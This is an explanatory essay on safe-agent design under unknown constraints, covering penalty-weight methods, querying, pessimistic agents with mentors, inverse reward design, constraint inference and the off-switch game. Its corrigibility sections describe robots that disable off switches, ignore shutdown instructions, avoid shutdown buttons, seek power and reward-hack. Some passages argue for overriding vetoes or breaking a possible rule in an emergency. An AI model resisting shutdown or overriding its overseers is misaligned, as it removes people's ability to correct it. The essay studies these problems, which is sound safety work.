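Here α is the rate of losses the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α and η are both 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.01. Nine such steps cancel one violation, so the weight settles at a level where about one step in ten is a violation.

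This leads to a guarantee. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss, and let λ₀ be the starting weight. After t + 1 steps, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

The result follows from a limit on the weight. Once the weight reaches λ̄, losses stop and it falls again, so it can never exceed λ̄ + η. The weight is also η times the running total of how far losses have exceeded the target, so limiting the weight limits the excess losses. Dividing by the number of steps gives the bound, which holds even if an opponent chooses the situations. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1, λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 0.8, for example, the bound is 14% after 100 steps and 5.9% after 1,000.

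The guarantee holds even if the overseers are poor judges, as long as they give every other action a score that differs somewhere from the baseline's. But if they can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones, the weight rises until the agent does little except the baseline action, so the quality of their judgment affects how much useful work the agent does.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with 13 categories of ethical violation, such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of each available choice, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the choices for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the choice with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

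| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed near or below the targets. The loosest target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but in *Pendragon Rising* every target reduced it by at least a fifth.

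The games show that the weight adjusts as intended, but they are a weak test of whether the method is needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and the system used these counts before each move to find the baseline, so it could have avoided all excess violations by choosing the most useful of the options with the lowest count. The method is more valuable when the loss becomes known only after the agent has acted. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds, with a somewhat looser bound, when losses are observed late or with random errors.

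They also compared their method with a fixed weight in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. The agent tried to reach a goal without entering squares that contained animals, and the overseers were AUP's own auxiliary values. At nearly equal violation rates (22.9% with the adjustable weight and 22.5% with the fixed one), the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. In sample journeys of 70 steps, the agent with the adjustable weight harmed fewer animals in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and slightly more in total. The target applied to how often the agent did any harm, regardless of how many animals it harmed.

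With ordinary overseers, the method has AUP's form but no longer preserves options. The penalty measures how differently overseers rate two actions, which may be unrelated to what the agent could do afterwards. It also keeps AUP's absolute differences, so it penalizes the agent even for an action the overseers think is more honest than the baseline.

The guarantee covers an average, which suits frequent and minor violations. A target of 5% over 1,000 steps permits about 50 violations, however serious each one is. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. Irreversible harm raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the weight rises only after a loss. A robot that starts with a weight of zero may break the first vase it meets before it becomes more careful.

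## Acting when some constraints are unknown

An agent that becomes careful only after a violation has to do some harm before it learns. To avoid the first violation, an agent must allow for constraints it has not been told about. How it should do this depends on whether the missing constraints are demands or prohibitions.

Suppose an agent can give three outputs, and someone will later demand a random non-empty set of them, as in Bennett's freedom theorem. The theorem doesn't include prohibitions, so suppose also that the owner forbids each output with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

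| Outputs permitted | Chance of compatibility with a random demand | Chance that the policy permits nothing forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7, or 0.143 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3/7, or 0.429 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.729 |

The weakest policy is therefore the safest when only demands are unknown, but the riskiest when only prohibitions are unknown. If both are unknown, the choice depends on how bad each kind of failure is. With these numbers, an agent that minimises its expected loss should permit all three outputs if permitting something forbidden is less than about five times as bad as failing a demand, and only one if it is worse than that. Permitting two is never the best choice, so a compromise is not always a good hedge.

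This calculation counts permitting a forbidden output as a failure even if the agent never gives that output. But an agent that permits all three outputs does no harm as long as it always gives one that the owner allows. Several hedging methods therefore look for an action that is acceptable whichever constraints turn out to be real.

### Asking before acting

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world by its features, such as whether a carpet is clean or where a box stands. The agent knows that some features are free, meaning it may change them, and that others are locked, meaning it must not. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

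In effect, the agent keeps a version space of constraints. With n unknown features, there are 2ⁿ hypotheses about which ones the user has locked, and a plan that changes none of these features is acceptable under every hypothesis. The agent uses linear programming to look for the plan of this kind with the highest reward. Each variable x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The program sets x(s, a) to zero for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

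The best plan of this kind may be slow, so the agent can ask the user about some of the unknown features. It first works out which answers could matter. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The algorithm finds the quickest path, which would dirty a carpet, then treats the carpet as locked and plans again. The next path moves a box and opens a door, so the algorithm considers locking those too. It finds four features worth asking about. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or an outer door, because no best plan changes them, whatever the user allows.

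If the user will answer only one query, about at most k features, Zhang and colleagues have the agent choose it by minimax regret. A query's regret is how much worse the agent's resulting plan is than the plan it could have had after the best query of the same size. For each query, the agent finds the set of free features that makes this regret largest, then picks the query whose largest regret is smallest. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten randomly placed carpets, their algorithm always found a minimax-regret query and was much faster than checking every possible query. A simpler greedy method did about as well when k was small but fell behind when the agent could be more selective.

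A badly chosen query can waste the user's time, but it can't cause a violation, because the agent changes only features it knows to be free. This guarantee depends on a complete model of how the world works, a list of every feature the user cares about, and correct answers from the user.

Sometimes no plan is known to be safe at the start. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the robot ask which features it may change until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. The robot assigns each feature a probability of being free to change and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. Suppose one route changes features A and B, and another changes A and C. A is free with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average, because if A is locked,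 both routes are ruled out. Asking about B first, then C if B is locked, and A last takes 2.24.

Finding the best sequence of questions is slow, at about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Two quicker rules came close to the best average. They favour questions that help both to find a safe route and to prove that none exists.

### The cleaning robot's questions

The cleaning robot can use the same method. Suppose the vase and the door each independently have a 50% chance of being protected. The owner answers truthfully, and each answer takes one minute.

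If the robot asks about the vase and learns that it is unprotected, it takes the direct route and finishes after two minutes. If the vase is protected, the robot asks about the door. It then finishes after four minutes if it may unlock the door, and after seven if it has to go round. The average is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 7 = 3.75 minutes

| Plan | Average time | Longest time | Chance of a violation |
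|---|---|---|---|
| Take the direct route without asking | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ask about the vase, then the door if necessary | 3.75 | 7 | 0 |
| Ask about the door, then the vase if necessary | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Ask about both before moving | 4.25 | 7 | 0 |
| Go round without asking | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Asking about the vase first therefore saves an average of 1.25 minutes compared with going round, without violating any constraints. At least one question is worth asking if an answer takes less than two minutes.

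The table also shows that a cautious agent's best choice depends on what it is trying to limit. To minimise its longest possible time, the robot should go round without asking, because asking could take seven minutes. To minimise regret, it should ask, because going round can take four minutes longer than the quickest permitted route, while asking about the vase first never takes more than two minutes longer. Similarly, in tests in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower regret under the user's true reward than policies chosen for the best worst case.

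These figures depend on the owner answering accurately. If the owner wrongly describes a protected vase as unprotected one time in twenty, the robot breaks a protected vase on 2.5% of its trips. The figures also depend on whether the constraints are independent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the robot knows all the boxes in a building follow the same rule, it needs to ask about only one.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

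Asking about features requires someone to list them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that would avoid failures its designers could not describe. Their agent has a large set of world-models that each predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It starts by giving every model some probability and updates these probabilities as it learns.

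A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.03, and breaking a vase is disastrous only in the third. At β = 0.8 the agent considers only the first two models and ignores the danger, but at β = 0.95 it also considers the third and leaves the vase alone.

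Such an agent would avoid trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent is more likely to let the mentor choose its action when the mentor seems able to get much more reward than the agent can be sure of getting. It also defers whenever the worst case for every policy is a reward of zero.

If the true world-model is in the agent's set and the mentor's policy is among the policies it considers, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The probability that it defers falls towards zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result. Let E be any event that a program can recognise, within certain limits on computing time and memory, from the agent's history of actions and observations. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

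1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c depends on E.

The proof uses a second world-model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so the second model's probability stays at c times that of the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the second model among those it considers, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or defers to the mentor. This is a least-commitment rule, since the agent avoids E because it still considers a model that its evidence can't rule out.

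The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent learns which model is probably true. If this raised w to 0.9, a β of 0.999991 would be enough.

The theorem also applies to gaining power. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability, causing an unprecedented event never helps the agent earn reward. If nobody has taken the master key before, for example, a sufficiently pessimistic robot has nothing to gain by taking it. AUP penalises changes in what an agent could achieve, whereas this agent expects no benefit from the extra power. The protection ends once the event has a precedent, such as the mentor picking up the key.

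The theorem also applies to good unprecedented events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of disaster will also avoid being the first to cure a disease. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

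Nobody could run this agent with a realistic set of world-models, because the calculations would be intractable. Its performance guarantees also apply to the long run and don't give a time by which the agent will match the mentor. Later work relaxes some of the requirements. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment asks a mentor for help.

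The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) can have several mentors. It normally maximises expected reward, but hands control to a mentor when its estimate of future value falls too low, and also at random, less and less often. This is meant to let the agent perform well without doing anything that all the mentors would avoid. Adding a mentor can therefore widen the range of things the agent may do but can't narrow it, so one reckless mentor weakens the protection.

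### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers also leave constraints out of a reward function because they don't foresee every situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. If the robot optimises her reward function literally, it may drive through lava, because the function doesn't penalise doing so.

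Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. They assume that she was likely to write a function if it would produce good behaviour in the places she had in mind. In their model, the probability of the written reward, given the true reward, is proportional to

exp(b × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

where b measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written reward to the true one. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava. Alice's choice therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

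Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava because, as with the agent that never learns its reward, maximising expected reward is the same as maximising the average of the possible reward functions. Suppose Alice designed the cleaning robot's reward in rooms without vases, and the robot's reward estimates for breaking one range from a gain of six minutes to a loss of six minutes, with an average of zero. A robot that maximises expected reward will break the vase to save four minutes, while one that plans for the worst case will go round it.

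Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample reward functions from the robot's beliefs and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward. They tested this in Lavaland, a grid where the training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. When the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took its reward function literally entered it. It also avoided a form of reward hacking in which lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to another. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified as a target.

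All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier trained without any examples of lava. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that, besides the written reward, the method requires the robot to know which reward functions the designer was choosing between and how an agent would behave under each. The prior must also give some weight to the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values would probably not express what Alice wants.

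Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward function has its zero. Suppose two reward functions remain plausible:

| Action | Reward under function 1 | Reward under function 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the target | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The robot goes to the target. But adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change how it ranks the options, so we could also measure each reward relative to staying put. Going to the target is then worth −1 under function 1 and +2 under function 2. Its worst case is −1, compared with 0 for staying put, so the robot stays put. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is desirable for a robot to tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. In their tests, however, the robot did best when they measured rewards relative to typical behaviour in training. They expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

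The robot also avoids good surprises. If it finds a pot of gold that Alice did not anticipate, it stays away because the gold is as unfamiliar as the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) continues this line of work and still uses cautious planning, such as maximising the worst-case reward.

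### Inferring prohibitions from behaviour

People's actions can reveal rules they never state. If a caretaker in a hurry always unlocks the door instead of walking past the vase, the vase is probably off limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They assume the agent already knows the reward people are pursuing and has to infer only the constraints.

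Like Ziebart and colleagues' work on taxi drivers, the method uses a maximum-entropy model of behaviour, in which the probability that someone takes a path is proportional to exp(reward of the path). A constraint removes some paths, which makes each remaining path more probable. The algorithm therefore searches for the constraint that removes the most probability without removing any path that people have taken.

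Suppose the reward for each route is minus its length in minutes, and the robot has only ever seen the caretaker use the door.

| Constraint | Direct | Through the door | Going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Vase protected | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Vase protected and long route forbidden | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A constraint that protects the vase explains the caretaker's behaviour much better than no constraint. Forbidding the long route as well improves the fit slightly, although a careful observer would say that the caretaker avoids it only because it is slow. Scobee and Sastry point out the general problem that if the algorithm can choose any set of constraints, it will forbid everything that nobody has demonstrated. This is the opposite of Bennett's preference for the weakest hypothesis, and the risk is also the opposite. The robot rarely breaks a rule but may be unable to meet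 a new demand.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the improvement is too small. They use Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour. In this example, protecting the vase reduces the mismatch by 1.28, and forbidding the long route would reduce it by only 0.05. With the 0.1 threshold from their main tests, the robot would stop after protecting the vase.

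This stopping rule does not account for how many times the robot has watched the caretaker. One trip through the door leads to the same conclusion as a hundred, although an unconstrained caretaker would choose the door 27% of the time. The same caretaker would choose it four times in a row only 0.5% of the time. Scobee and Sastry did find that more demonstrations led to fewer false constraints.

If an algorithm adds constraints one at a time, its first two remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove. However many it adds, they remove at least about 63% of what the best set of the same size would remove.

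In a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm identified most of the constraints correctly. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move leads away from the goal and nobody would have made it anyway. The omission does no harm while the task stays the same, but a robot with a different destination might break the rule. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, the algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it.

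The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraints, and its formula is exact only if actions have no random effects. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with random outcomes. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) shows how to train maximum-entropy policies to follow several kinds of demonstrated constraint at once.

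*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on Scobee and Sastry's formulation. Methods of this kind can learn complicated constraints, but the agent usually has to explore, and it may break constraints while learning. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations. They train a model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions, and use it to simulate small changes to what the expert did. If the expert had already found the best permitted behaviour, any altered path that would have earned more reward must break a constraint somewhere.

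The researchers tested this in four simulated mazes. They measured accuracy as the area that was both truly unsafe and marked unsafe, divided by the area that was either. The new method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from possibly unsafe behaviour. In five simulated robot tasks, the new method produced 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE, though in three of them the robot also earned less reward. In one task, a four-legged robot still broke the constraint on about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

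These are good results for learning without unsafe data, but they assume that the expert's reward is known and that the expert is close to optimal. If the caretaker uses the door out of habit, the robot will infer a nonexistent rule about the vase. If the caretaker carelessly walks past a protected vase, the robot will conclude that it may do the same.

### Constraints missing from the list

Asking questions doesn't protect the freshly varnished floor on the long route, because none of the robot's hypotheses covers it. The robot will ask about the vase and the door, receive truthful answers, and then ruin the floor. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent pushes a box across a rug because its model doesn't include that this dirties the rug. The paper's remedies come from outside the agent's model. Users can give feedback or change the environment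 so that the harm doesn't arise.

Another remedy is to ask about whole plans as well as features. If the robot asks "May I go round?", the owner can say no because of the varnish, even though the robot cannot represent varnish. This works only if the owner foresees the problem. Cohen and Hutter make this point about people who supervise an AI system and step in when necessary. A person might never cause a certain disaster themselves, yet fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to it.

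Their own agent depends less on anyone's foresight, because its set of world-models already includes disasters that nobody has described. But choosing its level of pessimism, β, still takes foresight. If the agent gives very little prior probability to a world where varnish matters, then c is very small, and an ordinary value of β will leave that world out.

### When caution leaves nothing to do

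Adding hypotheses makes it less likely that the real constraint is missing, but leaves fewer actions that every hypothesis allows. If every route is forbidden by at least one of the robot's hypotheses, the robot can't take any route without asking.

Suppose the long route affects twenty things, and each has a 1% chance of being protected. The chance that the robot violates no constraints is about 82%. A rule that allows a route only if it is safe under every hypothesis would reject this one, just as it would if each chance were 50%. Asking about all twenty things would take twenty minutes, while the trip itself takes five.

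To be useful, a robot must therefore ignore some possibilities, and someone has to decide which. With β, this decision depends on probability alone. That is reasonable if the possible harms are similar, but a 1% chance of a scuffed floor and a 1% chance of an injury shouldn't be treated the same. A better rule would also depend on how bad and how permanent each harm would be, although this again requires information about what people value. Extreme caution also has drawbacks in practice. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

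A mentor can reduce the paralysis. Once the robot has seen the caretaker use the long route safely many times, it has evidence against most of the models in which the route is dangerous. This works only if a mentor is available and has dealt with similar situations. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain whenever a situation looks too unfamiliar. The agent learns only when it can be sure that a mistake would not be catastrophic. This rule is sensible when abstaining is harmless.

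### When doing nothing breaks a duty

A robot that stays still can't break a vase or unlock a door. Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this "trivially safe" and rule it out by requiring the robot to reach its goal. If the robot proves that it can't reach the goal without changing something it isn't allowed to change, it stops and tells the user. This is the right response when the task can wait.

Now suppose that someone on the far side of the room needs an inhaler within three minutes. Going round takes five, which is too long. The robot has time for only one question. If it asks about the vase and learns that the vase is unprotected, it arrives after two minutes. If the vase is protected, the robot can still arrive in time by unlocking the door, but only if it doesn't ask about the door first.

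| Plan if the vase turns out to be protected | Arrives in time | Breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never do anything that might be forbidden | 50% | 0 |
| Unlock the door without asking | 100% | 25% |

Neither plan is acceptable under every hypothesis, because unlocking the door may be against the owner's wishes and leaving it locked means arriving late with the inhaler. The robot therefore has to compare the two failures. Once it knows that the vase is protected, there is an even chance that the door is protected too, so it should unlock the door unless doing so against the owner's wishes would be more than twice as bad as arriving late. Because the delivery is an inhaler, the robot should clearly unlock the door, but it would fail to do so if it treated every unknown feature as locked.

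If the robot had asked about both rules the day before, then in three cases out of four it could have arrived in time without breaking either. In the remaining case, both objects are protected and no permitted route is fast enough. The robot would then need to know which rule the owner would rather it broke in an emergency, and it would not have learned that by asking what is protected.

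## Asking, deferring and leaving options with people

When the robot asks about a whole plan, and not only about the vase and the door, the owner makes the last decision.

An agent that doesn't know what people will want can keep an option open for itself or leave it with someone else. For example, a robot could take the master key in case somebody wants the mop from a locked room, or leave the key with the caretaker, who can open the door herself.

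### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot's choice between acting and leaving the decision to a person. The robot wants to maximise her utility but doesn't know U, the value to her of the action it is considering. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

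Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. If the person always knows which it is and vetoes only the harmful action, the expected values are

acting at once: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

deferring: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

The difference of 2.0 is the expected harm that her veto prevents. In general,

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The same inequality showed earlier why an agent that expects to learn its reward has a reason to keep its options open. Here it applies to a choice between acting and switching off, which the person makes instead of the robot, and the robot need never find out what U was. Leaving the decision open is worth the same to the robot whoever makes it, provided that they know U and choose accordingly.

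People make mistakes, however. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

2.4 × (1 − e) − 2.0 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This is more than 0.4 only while e is below about 0.45. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.2 and the robot would do better to act. Deferring is worthwhile only if her veto carries information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that without that information, her veto is no more useful than a shutdown caused by a bolt of lightning. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

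A single error rate is a simplification, since people may be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 5, she allows the good action 69% of the time and the harmful one 27% of the time, and deferring is worth about 1.1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

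A person can also make the wrong choice because she lacks information. If the owner hasn't heard that someone needs an inhaler, she may stop the robot from unlocking the door, although she would approve if she knew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a robot has private information, the best joint strategy sometimes has it avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. Allowing limited communication between them can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that are enough for a robot of this kind to respect shutdown requests, including that it knows what the person has observed and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

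### Deference after learning

The robot defers because it is uncertain, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. With the same payoffs of +4 and −5, the figures change as follows:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.10 | 3.60 | 12% |
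| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Once a robot has learned all it can about what people want, their objections give it no new information, and it behaves like a robot with a fixed goal. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The problem can arise before the robot has finished learning. Suppose the owner errs 10% of the time, but the robot could find out U for certain by reading her old letters. Deferring is worth 1.96, while disabling the off switch, reading the letters and then deciding is worth 2.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

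One reply, which is correct, is that a robot with accurate beliefs does no harm by overriding a mistaken veto. If it is 99% sure that an action is good and the person errs 5% of the time, about 84% of her vetoes will be mistakes, so overriding her vetoes is better for her on average. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot's beliefs are wrong, and the 84% figure is then wrong too, because it is calculated from those beliefs.

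Another reply is that learning may never finish, because people's wishes are complicated and change over time, so a robot might remain uncertain for as long as we need it to. But a designer can't guarantee this by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. How much the robot defers therefore depends on how much it has left to learn, which the designer doesn't control.

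### When the robot's model is wrong

The hypotheses that Mitchell's learner kept could all agree and still be wrong if its language could not express the true concept. A robot that learns what people want can fail in the same way. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), the robot will not obey even its first order if none of the reward functions it considers would make that order the best choice.

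In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot serves a person's reward function without knowing what that function is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so that it values the harmful outcome at +54. A faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the person tells it, so it always takes the risk. The person loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her overall average cannot be positive, however she instructs the robot.

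Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. The robot is still uncertain about her preferences, but going ahead is better under every possibility it considers. Hard-coding obedience to the instruction helps, because she can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This gives an average of 0.9.

Carey shows that this remedy is also fragile. If the robot can avoid the place where the button works, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down should make it indifferent to the button, but it will avoid the button for any small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

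*Should Robots be Obedient?* also proposes a way for a robot to test whether its model is wrong. The robot obeys at first while checking whether the model predicts the person's orders, and it keeps obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey replies that a flaw elsewhere can defeat this check. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one may record both as the same action, predict the person's choices perfectly, and still carry out the bad one every time.

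Carey concludes that value learning is "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The button should depend on a small piece of code that engineers can verify, not on all of the robot's beliefs being right, and the robot should have some incentive to keep that code. This is a sound engineering principle, but Carey leaves open how to design such a system.

Other proposals don't require the robot to be uncertain about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a robot that is already trying to serve a person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's idea that training could reward deference directly and penalise avoiding shutdown until deference becomes a stable habit. Whether that habit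 would hold in new situations depends on how training generalises.

### Valuing information without deferring

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, challenges the inference that an AI that values information will defer to people. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice a hotel. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's veto is perfectly reliable, asking her first is worth 40.5 on average, but if she gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

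Free information can't make an ordinary expected-utility maximiser worse off on average, because the maximiser can always ignore it. An agent that defers can't ignore what it is told. If Alice errs 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7 to Rob, while listening to her and then deciding for himself is worth 40, since he would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob can therefore value her opinion without deferring to it.

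Some agents don't value free information. The standard theorem that agents should value it, which I. J. Good proved in 1967, assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, so a sophisticated agent should allow for the possibility that it will update wrongly. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may also prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead them. So may agents that avoid relying on uncertain probabilities. This is a problem for designers who want cautious agents, because these forms of caution can also weaken an agent's reason to listen to people.

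High stakes sometimes strengthen the case for deferring. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is worth +4, but the possible harm is −500 instead of −5. Acting at once is then worth −1.04 on average, and deferring is the best choice even if the person errs up to 44% of the time. A confident robot would therefore still ask before taking a possibly disastrous action, if it recognised how large the harm could be.

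Neth answers this with an example in which Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob's prior gives too little weight to the possibility that people would hate this, Rob will go ahead. The off-switch game was attractive partly because designers would not have to specify exactly what people value, but specifying a suitable prior may be just as hard.

Neth grants that an agent might defer in nearly all cases, but argues that a single failure could be catastrophic and that we have no good reason to expect failures to be very rare. Uncertainty therefore does not guarantee deference, though it can be necessary for it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, a robot that keeps its off switch must have some uncertainty about her preferences.

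### Measuring people's power

A robot can leave choices with people without learning what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that rewards a robot for increasing what people could achieve. Because the robot never forms beliefs about people's actual goals, it can't become so sure of them that it stops deferring.

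The designer gives it a set of possible goals for each person, where a goal is an event such as reaching a certain room. For each goal g, the robot estimates v(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if she wanted to, with a discount for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes, her habits, what she expects of others and what the robot itself will do. Her power, in bits, is

W = log₂ (v(g₁)² + v(g₂)² + …)

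A person's power, in bits, is log₂ of the sum of the squared probabilities with which she can achieve each possible goal if she tries. If she can be sure of achieving any one of k goals, her power is log₂ k. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which together could lead to four different outcomes, is worth 0 bits, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

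Like POWER, W measures how well someone could do under many goals. But W measures what a person could achieve, whereas POWER and the penalties in attainable utility preservation measure what the agent could achieve.

To combine several people, let X = 2ᵂ be the effective number of goals each can achieve. At each step the robot receives the reward

−(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^η

and it tries to increase the discounted total. Setting η above 1 discourages it from sacrificing people's power at one time for more at another. The robot chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best, as a precaution against faults in the measure.

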